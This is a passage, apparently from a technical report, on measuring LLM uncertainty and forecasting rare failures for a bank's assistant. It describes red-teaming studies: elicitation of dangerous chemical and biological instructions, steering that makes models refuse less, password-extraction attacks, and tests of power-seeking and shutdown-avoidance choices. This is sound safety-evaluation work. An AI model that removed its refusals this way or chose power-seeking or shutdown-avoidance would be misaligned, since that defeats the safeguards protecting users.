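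The standard calculation uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. With two possible answers, entropy is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when each has half. The calculation then splits the total into the two kinds of uncertainty introduced earlier, aleatoric (from chance) and epistemic (from lack of knowledge):

total uncertainty = entropy of the models' average prediction

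aleatoric part = average of the models' separate entropies

epistemic part = total − aleatoric part

Suppose two models estimate the probability that "problem with my card" means a lost card. If both give 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and so is each model's own entropy. All the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, and the sensible response is to ask the customer. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is zero. All the uncertainty then counts as epistemic, which suggests collecting more examples of such messages.

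Training several large language models is expensive, so developers often sample one model repeatedly and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a method based on this agreement, fitting it on one group of languages and applying it to another. The method's average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities.

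### Whether the two parts can be separated

Much recent work gives reason to doubt that the bank can rely on the split to decide when to question the customer and when to collect data. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) cite a study by Mucsányi and colleagues that compared the aleatoric and epistemic estimates across a wide range of methods. The rank correlations between the two were 0.8 to 0.999, so inputs that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. The aleatoric estimate also detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic estimate, which is meant to detect them.

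The epistemic estimate has further problems. According to *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), several studies found that it can shrink as models get larger, even when the gaps in their training data remain. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators do little better than chance when the data are truly ambiguous. Young proves that disagreement in an ensemble can reflect how developers trained it. Under one kind of training, the models converge on the same prediction, so disagreement falls to zero even though the missing fact is still unknown. Under another, disagreement measures only the random starting values, at a scale the developers chose. In an experiment with the first kind of training, disagreement fell about a thousandfold while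 the true uncertainty stayed the same.

Researchers also disagree about what "irreducible" means. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trained neural networks of different sizes on an artificial problem whose true probabilities they knew. The smallest networks were more uncertain than the problem warranted. More data would not have removed the excess, so it would count as aleatoric under the textbook rule, but larger networks removed it.

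Sale and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Alamri and colleagues, defend the distinction. They argue that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a stated setup, which specifies whether developers may add data, add features or choose a richer model. On this view, the failures come from particular formulas rather than from the distinction itself. Alamri and colleagues largely agree, and recommend always naming the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* goes further, starting from the decision to be made and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action.

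The defence supports the concept, but the estimates remain highly correlated. The bank can still use disagreement as a general warning sign if it checks on marked answers that disagreement predicts errors. It should not use the split to choose between questioning customers and collecting data unless it has tested that use too.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model, however poorly calibrated, but it needs labelled cases that the model was not trained on.

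Suppose the assistant first sorts each message into one of 20 kinds of request, such as "lost card" or "disputed payment", and gives each kind a probability. Staff label 999 messages by hand, and the bank then does the following.

1. For each labelled message, it computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct kind. A high score means the model did badly.
2. It sorts the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
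3. It multiplies n + 1 by the chosen rate, rounding up if necessary, and takes the score at that position as the cut-off. Here 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so the cut-off is the 900th smallest score.
4. For each new message, it outputs every kind whose score, again 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 900th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every kind with a probability of at least 15%. A message rated 97% "lost card" gets a set containing only that kind, while a message rated 80% "lost card" and 16% "stolen card" gets both, and the assistant can ask which one the sender means.

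The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new message comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the score of its correct kind is equally likely to take any position in the ranking of all 1,000 scores. The set contains the correct kind exactly when that position is among the first 900, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. In general, the probability that the set contains the right answer is at least the chosen rate.

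This argument requires exchangeable data, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 messages was equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging source meet this condition, but it fails if some messages came before a change of fees and others came after.

The 90% is also an average over inputs. Fluent writers send nine in ten of the messages, and the sets could contain the right kind for 94% of those messages but only 54% of the rest and still average 90%. The bank can compute a separate cut-off for the second group, but only if it can recognise the group and has labelled messages from it. The guarantee also doesn't imply that sets with a single answer are right 90% of the time. Finally, the 90% is an average over possible calibration samples, and with a particular sample of 999 messages the true rate will usually lie between 88% and 92%.

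Guaranteeing a high rate requires many labelled cases. With 999 cases, the highest rate that has a cut-off is 99.9%, and that cut-off is the largest score among them. A cut-off for 99.99% requires at least 9,999 cases. With fewer, the set must include every possible answer to meet the guarantee.

The guarantee can fail even if the customers stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) ran eight language models at fixed settings for numerical precision and randomness, but computed some of the cut-offs at other settings. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On one dataset, they did so 90.2% of the time when the settings matched, 63.9% on average when they did not, and 50.8% in the worst mismatch. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the corresponding figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%. More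 cautious cut-off rules restored the target in nearly all cases. The bank should therefore recompute its cut-offs if its vendor compresses the model.

### Withholding doubtful answers

With any of these scores, the bank can set a threshold and hand conversations to staff when the assistant's confidence falls below it. Researchers call this abstention. The table shows how abstention might work for the minor failures if the bank ranked its 3,000 test conversations by confidence and found 30 of the 60 failures in the lowest 5%, 48 in the lowest 20% and 54 in the lowest half.

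| Share handed to staff | Failures avoided a month | Failures remaining a month | Good answers withheld a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 20% | 160,000 | 40,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 50% | 180,000 | 20,000 | 4,820,000 |

At first the bank gives up four good answers for each failure it avoids. When it moves from 20% to 50%, it gives up about 150 good answers for each additional failure it avoids, because most of the remaining failures are answers the assistant was confident in.

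Costs determine where the threshold should be. If a staff conversation costs $4 and correcting a wrong fee costs $80, handing over is cheaper whenever the chance of error exceeds 5%. This rule needs calibrated confidence. In the earlier example, answers with a reported confidence of 96% appear to have an expected cost of $3.20 each, so the assistant would give them. Since 11% of them are wrong, the real expected cost is $8.80, more than twice that of a staff conversation.

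### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The bank can also withhold an answer because the question is unusual. Identifying unusual questions is called anomaly detection, and it doesn't require judging the answer. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes two families of methods. Distance methods measure how far a new input is from the nearest training example. Density methods fit a probability distribution to the training data and flag inputs that have a low probability under it.

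Both depend on how the system represents its inputs. Comparing images pixel by pixel is of little use, so researchers compare the internal features that a neural network has learned. But a network learns only the features that its training task requires, and these may not separate new things from old ones. Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six classes of image and then showed it images from four others. In the network's feature space, the known classes lay away from the centre, while most of the new images stayed near it and others landed among the known classes. A customer's question about a bank's new mortgage could similarly land among questions about the old one. Training on much broader data has improved detection considerably, but Dietterich notes that no method can guarantee that it will detect all novelty.

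When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms are false, as they were for a grader looking for rare failures. If 1 message in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, only about 1 alarm in 12 will be real. Many of the unfamiliar messages it catches would be harmless, since a model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly.

### Confident errors

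Even a perfectly calibrated system gets some of its most confident answers wrong. If the assistant answers with an accurate 99% confidence in 9 million conversations a month, 90,000 of those conversations still contain a wrong answer, and the wrong answers have the same confidence scores as the correct ones.

Suppose the bank raised its overdraft fee in January and nobody updated the assistant's instructions. The assistant still quotes the old fee, and none of these methods alerts the bank to the error. The assistant gives that answer with 99% confidence every time the bank samples it, and other models with the same instructions give the same answer. The question is common, so an anomaly detector is unlikely to flag it. A conformal set would probably contain only the old fee, which matches the labelled cases from before January.

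Alamri and colleagues express this limit in a formula. They measure how badly reality would account for a model's predictions, averaged over the models that training might have produced. This expected loss has three parts: the distance between the average prediction and reality, the disagreement among the models, and the average uncertainty of each model. Developers can compute the last two from predictions alone, but the first requires knowing the truth, or at least having a sample of correct answers. In one of the paper's examples, an event has a true probability of 70%. A model that predicts 70% and a model that predicts 30% have the same entropy, so only a comparison with real outcomes shows which is wrong.

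## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the tests

The bank's 3,000 test conversations contained no serious failures, but that result is still consistent with up to about 10,000 serious failures a month after release. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent once a model is widely used.

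A pass-or-fail record doesn't show how narrowly the assistant passed each test. Suppose the assistant answered two test questions without disclosing anything, and the bank then asks each of them another 1,000 times. The first question never leads to a disclosure, but the second leads to five, so it has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of causing one whenever a customer asks it. If the bank scores every question by how close it comes to causing a failure, it can learn about failures that haven't happened yet, even when the assistant has passed every test.

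### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They call the chance that an input leads to a defined behaviour the input's elicitation probability, p. Testers can estimate p by sampling many replies to the same input. If the failure is one exact sentence, they can instead calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in that sentence, which takes much less compute.

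Harmful requests often have a small but non-zero probability of eliciting a harmful answer, even from models trained to refuse them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on 313 harmful requests. Only 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer when Llama-3.1-8B gave just its most likely reply, but 74% produced at least one when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request.

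Much of the danger usually comes from the few inputs with the highest p, and 10 million customers will ask some questions with a higher p than any of the bank's 3,000. Jones and colleagues' method forecasts the highest p among the customers' questions.

1. Measure p for each test input and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out the small probabilities: one in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37.
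2. Rank the scores to estimate S(ψ), the share of inputs that score above ψ. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, stands for roughly one input in 1,000.
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores.
4. The worst of n inputs should score about as high as the level that one input in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast, −(log n + b)/a.

The calculation is easy to follow with two points instead of ten. Suppose one question in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.7. The line through these points has a = −7.68 and b = −19.96. Each time the questions become ten times rarer, the score rises by 0.3.

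| Share of questions with a higher score | ψ | Chance of failure, p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Tests |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.7 | 0.4% | Tests |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.1 | 5% | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 questions should therefore cause a failure about 5% of the time, even though no question in the tests had a failure probability much above 0.4%.

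The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which each equal step up in score divides the share of inputs that score higher by about the same factor.

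The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the highest scores. The forecast for 100,000 questions would rise from 5% to 11% if the score exceeded by one question in 1,000 were −1.6 instead of −1.7, and would fall to 1.7% if it were −1.8. Scores of −1.6, −1.7 and −1.8 correspond to failure probabilities of 0.7%, 0.4% and 0.24%, and the bank would need thousands of replies per question to tell these apart reliably.

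The worst question accounts for only part of the risk. If the bank received 10 million questions a month, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disclosure, it could expect ten disclosures a month even though no single question was likely to cause one. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all inputs, and the share of inputs whose p exceeds a chosen threshold.

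### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote requests designed to extract instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. It wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers calculated the probability that each of four models would give a particular harmful answer to each request. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and compared the forecasts with the true values.

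When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast behavior over 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The researchers were measuring the chance of one exact sentence, so the probabilities were very small, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points.

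Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for a release decision than forecasts that are too high. The method underestimated the worst request 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did so 72% of the time. When predicting how many inputs would exceed a threshold that no test input had reached, the simpler method was off by three to four orders of magnitude on average, compared with about 0.8 for the line-fitting method.

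Two further experiments came closer to ordinary use. In one, the researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained a key ingredient, however it worded the instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. In the other experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about, for example, gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

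In all these experiments, the test inputs and the later inputs came from the same source. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would have cost too much. The bank would extrapolate from 3,000 conversations to 10 million, more than three thousandfold.

### Why forecasts go wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast error into parts. The first is noise in the ranking. The highest of 1,000 scores is treated as a one-in-1,000 score, but by luck it might be a one-in-300 or one-in-5,000 score. This noise has the same form for every model, and with ten scores it makes forecasts slightly too high on average. The second part depends on whether the tail (the few inputs on which failure is most likely) follows a straight line. If scores climb faster than the line as inputs become rarer,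 the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high.

The third part appears when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests happened to miss. Suppose one message in 10,000 to the bank comes from an executor dealing with a dead customer's accounts. A sample of 1,000 messages would contain none of these about 90% of the time, whereas the first 100,000 real messages would contain about ten. Two assistants might behave identically except that one refuses to discuss the accounts with executors and the other discloses them nine times in ten. Both would get the same scores on a sample without executors, so any forecast based on those scores would be the same for both and badly wrong for at least one.

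Tests can miss rare failures even when their inputs closely match real ones overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough inputs, two sets can be almost indistinguishable by standard statistical measures and still differ by any chosen amount in their worst scores.

They also tested the forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The failure was a reply beginning with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true worst probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the predicted one. Larger models were no easier or harder to forecast than smaller ones.

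These figures come from samples of only 44 prompts, far fewer than the bank has. In a separate analysis of a similar score on one small model, forecasts for ten times as many prompts as were tested were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The bank therefore can't correct the method by multiplying every forecast by a fixed safety factor. The results from 44 prompts look worse than those of Jones and colleagues partly because the samples are small, but probably also because real prompts are more varied than requests written by one model.

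### Training a model to be forecastable

The shape of the tail depends on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. In forecastability training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small group to represent the tests and a large group to represent real use. They use the small group to forecast the worst scores in the large one, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

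Training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In an early version of the training, forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score.

They tested the method on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 prompts representing real use usually contained at least one. Forecastability training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and so the error itself by a factor of nearly 8. Training the model just to leak less and correcting the forecasts afterwards each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Forecastability training also made the worst leak far less likely.

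A second test used a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training for better performance. Correcting the forecasts afterwards raised the factor to 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training with the same correction.

The gains on real prompts were smaller. The first attempts at training on WildChat ruined the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A version designed to change the model as little as possible left it answering normally and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. Forecasts improved on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. All the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and they were tested only on new prompts of the kinds used in training. If the bank's training set contained no executors, the training could not directly correct their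 scores.

The bank would also need access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which many vendors don't give their customers. It would then have to repeat its other tests on the retrained model.

### Importance sampling

Extrapolation requires p for each input, but estimating a small p by counting failures is slow. Importance sampling is faster because it draws replies from a second model that fails much more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

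Suppose a certain question can make the assistant disclose an account in two ways. It reads out the balance with a probability of 6 in a million, and it names the last payee with a probability of 4 in a million. The bank makes an unsafe version that reads out the balance 30% of the time and names the payee 10% of the time. It gives each failure a weight, which is its probability under the real assistant divided by its probability under the unsafe version:

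balance: 0.000006 / 0.3 = 0.00002

payee: 0.000004 / 0.1 = 0.00004

A sample of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version contains about 300 failures of the first type and 100 of the second. Their weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 1,000 replies gives 0.00001, the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

This estimate is right on average for any unsafe version that can produce every failure the real assistant can. If the unsafe version never named the payee, the estimate would be 6 in a million, and the bank could not tell from the sample that it was too low. If the unsafe version named the payee once in 10,000 replies, about nine samples in ten would still give 6 in a million. The tenth would contain one such reply, whose large weight would raise the estimate to 46 in a million. The estimates would still be correct on average, but a bank that runs the procedure once will probably get a number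 that is too low.

Angell and colleagues make their unsafe versions by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, which makes it less likely to refuse. They keep each unsafe version close to the original, for example by blending the two models' word probabilities, so that every reply the original could give remains possible. On tests of harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, the method matched plain sampling's results with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

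They also used the method to show how much the wording of a request matters. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply about once in 8 million tries. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the estimate was 28%. The researchers checked the method by drawing 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to confirm a rate of one in 8 million but did confirm that the worst rewordings were dangerous. A bank that tests one wording of "what is my balance?" should assume very little about how the system will handle others.

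The method needs the model's weights to build the unsafe version and another model to judge which replies are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering, although they explain how to extend it.

Importance sampling can also search over inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the general problem of low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, given a precisely specified source of inputs, when the property is too rare for random sampling to find. They compared importance sampling with extrapolation from the model's internal activity, using small models that always gave their most likely next word. Both methods gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the best.

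### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Suppose one conversation in ten reaches a particular account, one in ten of those gets past the identity check, and three further stages are equally hard. The failure rate is then 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. Testers estimate the probability of passing each stage separately, by making many copies of the runs that reached it and letting the copies continue in different ways. Unlike the milestone tests of AI agents described earlier, which start from prepared states, splitting starts from states that the system reached by itself.

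Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that plain sampling takes about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%, while splitting into five levels of 20,000 runs each takes about 100,000.

A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, so testers can copy a half-finished reply and have the model finish each copy separately. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) give each partial reply a weight. Suppose there are 100 partial replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and five have begun to discuss a particular account. The method replaces these five with 50 copies, which divide the total weight of 0.05 equally and so have 0.001 each. It cuts the other 95 to 50, which share the remaining 0.95. The model then finishes all 100 replies. If ten of the 50 copies end in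 a disclosure and none of the other replies do, the estimated disclosure rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%. Repeating the step several times within each reply makes much lower rates measurable.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the testers group the partial replies, but bad grouping makes it very imprecise. In one test, a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. Grouping partial stories by how toxic they already were required about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling, probably because the first few words of a story reveal little about how it will end. Grouping them by the model's internal activity at first, and by toxicity only later, required about half as many samples as plain sampling, a much smaller saving than the hundredfold one in the textbook calculation.

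On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the better grouping had errors of 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues with the same number of samples. The failures in this comparison occurred at rates between 0.25% and 4%, so they were not very rare. Splitting has another advantage if the bank later widens its definition of a failure, for instance to include hints about a balance, because all the replies come from the real model and the bank can judge the old ones again. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition in a test, estimates from reused importance samples were off by up to 61%, while those from splitting were off by at most 14%.

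The forecast depends on a good measure of how close a run is to failure. Engineers usually write this measure by hand, which is hard to do for conversations. Wang and colleagues instead learn it from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. On attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The bank has no recorded disclosures to learn from, so it would first have to provoke some.

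### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Researchers need a measure of error to compare these methods, but the usual ones work poorly for tiny probabilities. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in a million. One method estimates 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too high, and another finds no failures and estimates zero. The first method's squared error is 81 times the second's, so the method that missed the danger appears much better. Comparing logarithms has the opposite problem, because a single estimate of zero gives a method an infinite error, however accurate its other estimates are.

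Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July, propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and depends mainly on the ratio between the estimate and the truth. For a true rate q and an estimate p̂, it is

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = q to t = p̂

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and a further weight makes rare and very rare events count about equally. The exponent α sets the penalty for guessing too low relative to guessing too high. An estimate ten times too low receives the same penalty as one ten times too high when α = 1.5, and nearly five times the penalty when α = 2.

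The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu used Wu and Hilton's test problems, with models of one, two and four layers and events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, a new form of splitting did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With heavier penalties for underestimates, the extrapolation method from Wu and Hilton's study did better, because it tends to overestimate. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. It may have looked better in Wu and Hilton's study because they adjusted each method's estimates using the true values before scoring them. Nobody can make that adjustment before a real release, because the true values are unknown.

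Even the "true" values in this comparison were uncertain. They came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so an event with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times. Before comparing methods, the bank should decide how heavily to penalize overestimates and underestimates. If an unexpected disclosure would do far more harm than a delayed release, a method that usually estimates somewhat too high may suit the bank better than one that is closer on average but sometimes far too low.

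### What each method assumes

| Method | What it estimates | What it requires | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from the highest scores | The worst of many more inputs than the testers tried | A score for every test input, and a tail that follows a straight line | The tail bends, or the tests lack a rare and dangerous kind of input |
| Importance sampling | How often a defined failure occurs, on one input or across a stated source of inputs | A second source of samples that fails more often, and the probability of each sample under both | The second source rarely or never produces some of the real failures |
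| Multilevel splitting | The same | A way to copy unfinished runs or vary finished ones, and a good measure of closeness to failure | The measure does not pick out the runs that are heading for failure |

The methods can be combined. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate p for 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, then used 30% of them to predict the worst of the rest, with good results. But both groups came from the same 309 requests. A random split puts rewordings of almost every request in each group, so the test shows that the forecast works for new wordings but provides little evidence about new subjects.

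Schwarzer and Niekum object that importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures during testing, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe. The bank can avoid most of this danger by testing on invented accounts. The danger would be harder to avoid with an agent that can send payments or run programs on live systems, and extrapolating from near misses is safer there.

All three methods also require someone to define the failure first. Scores for account disclosure would not have helped the bank predict false confirmations that a card is blocked. Kinds of failure that nobody has seen require a different sort of estimate.

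## Estimating how much failure remains undiscovered

The bank also wants to know how likely the next conversation is to show a kind of failure that its tests never produced. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass, meaning the total probability of all kinds of event absent from a sample. The bank can estimate it without knowing what those kinds are.

Suppose staff sort the 60 minor failures into 14 kinds. Six kinds occurred once and three occurred twice. The other five account for the remaining 48, including 25 out-of-date fees and 12 conversations that broke off when a customer mentioned a joint account.

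### The Good–Turing estimate

Take one conversation out of the 3,000 and imagine that it came after all the others. It would have shown something new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the record, which means that the kind occurred exactly once. Six of the 3,000 conversations meet that condition, so 6 in 3,000 is a natural estimate of the chance that the next conversation will show something new:

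missing mass ≈ s / n

Here n is the number of conversations and s is the number of kinds of failure that occurred exactly once. Conversations without a failure count as one more kind, which is too common to affect s. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

For the bank, the estimate is 0.2%, or 20,000 conversations a month with a kind of failure that the tests never produced. That would be about one failure in ten. These failures could all be of one kind or of thousands of different kinds, and the estimate doesn't measure how serious they are.

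The estimate s/n works because its average is close to the average missing mass. A kind with probability p occurs exactly once in n conversations with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and adding up all the kinds gives the average value of s/n, Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1). The same kind is absent from the sample with probability (1 − p)^n, so the average missing mass is Σ p(1 − p)^n. Each term in the second sum is the matching term in the first multiplied by 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare kinds. The sums never differ by more than 1/n, as Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) note in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*.

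Single samples vary more than the averages do. When s is much smaller than n, Rajaraman and colleagues' formula for the typical error reduces to about √(s + 2d)/n, where d is the number of kinds that occurred twice. For the bank, this error is √12/3,000, or 0.12 percentage points, so the figure of 20,000 could easily be 10,000 or 30,000 instead.

The estimate is zero when no kind of failure occurred exactly once, which is the bank's situation with serious failures. The rule of three is more useful in this case because its bound of 0.1% covers serious failures of every kind, including kinds nobody has listed, as long as the graders would have recognised one.

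### From insects to software bugs

Ecologists use the same estimate to judge what share of a forest's insects belong to species they have not yet caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program (the fuzzer) feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find faults. Before then, a researcher whose fuzzer had run for a week without finding a vulnerability had no accepted way to estimate the remaining risk. Here each input is an individual, and each behaviour, such as a path through the code, is a species. The share of inputs whose behaviour occurred only once estimates the chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour.

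Böhme tested this by running AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as AFL generated more inputs. This was encouraging because AFL bases new inputs on earlier discoveries, which violates the assumption of independent samples.

A fuzzer's estimate applies only to the fuzzer's inputs, and a bug that random inputs almost never trigger might affect every customer who signs in. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) therefore sample users in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They treat each encounter with a defect during a trial release as a random draw from the user population, so common habits count more than rare ones. The estimate s/n then describes how often users will meet a defect that testing missed, which is what a release decision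 depends on.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also call s/n an upper bound. They treat every kind that occurred once as a draw from an unlimited supply of new kinds, although some are ordinary kinds that happened to occur once. This makes s/n slightly too high on average, which also follows from the two sums above. But a developer has only one sample, and s/n can easily be too low in that sample. In the paper's simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true missing mass averaged 27.7%. The estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples, compared with 57% with 50 encounters and 89% with 100. They acknowledge the noise and suggest adding a separate bound on the sampling error.

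They also argue that a defect hidden behind another cannot affect more users than the one in front, because users must get past the front defect to reach it. This is reassuring only until someone repairs the front defect. The bank's assistant breaks off when a customer mentions a joint account, which happened in 12 of the 3,000 conversations. Because this kind of failure is already known, it adds nothing to s. After a repair, 0.4% of conversations would continue past the point that tests have reached, which is twice the estimated missing mass. The bank would need fresh conversations with the repaired assistant before it could trust a new estimate.

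### Bounds that hold for a single sample

A proper upper bound has to allow for an unlucky sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that holds for any distribution of kinds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the missing mass differs from s/n by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

With n = 3,000 and γ = 0.05, this margin is 9.3 percentage points. The bank's upper bound is therefore 9.5%, or 950,000 conversations a month. This bound doesn't help, because the bank already has a tighter one of about 2.6% on minor failures of all kinds together. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 26 million conversations.

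The bank can get a much better bound by splitting its record at random. Staff list the kinds of failure in one half, then count how many conversations in the other half show a kind that is not on the list. Suppose five of the 1,500 do. Because the list is fixed before the count, each conversation in the second half is a pass-or-fail test, and the exact method for counted failures applies. With five failures, the 95% upper bound is about 10.5/1,500, or 0.7%. Adding the kinds found in the second half can only reduce the share of conversations that show an unlisted kind, so the bound also holds for the list from all 3,000 conversations. The bank's upper bound is therefore 70,000 such conversations a month, 3.5 times the estimate.

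The bank may care more about the most common kind of failure that it missed, since one frequent failure could cause a scandal. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) derives bounds on the rate of that kind. The simplest version assumes that there are at most, say, 100 possible kinds. A kind with rate p goes unseen in 3,000 tests with a probability of about e^(−3,000p), and the chance that at least one of 100 such kinds goes unseen is at most 100 times as high. Setting this upper limit to 5% gives p = ln(100/0.05)/3,000, or about 0.25%. That is two and a half times the 0.1% that the rule of three gives for a kind that the bank named before testing.

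### Why no estimator works for every system

These bounds limit the absolute error. For rare failures the bank would prefer a small relative error, because 0.01% and 0.1% are close in absolute terms but differ by 9,000 conversations a month. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proved that no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample.

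The proof relies on pairs of kinds of failure that we cannot tell apart from the data. Suppose two kinds together affect 4 conversations in 10,000, and one is three times as common as the other, but nobody knows which. All the kinds rarer than these two together affect another 4 in 10,000. The tests find every kind more common than the pair, one of the pair, and none of the rarer kinds. If they found the rarer of the pair, the missing mass is 3 + 4 = 7 in 10,000. If they found the more common one, it is 1 + 4 = 5 in 10,000. The test record could be identical in both cases, so any formula would give the same answer for both and be wrong for at least one.

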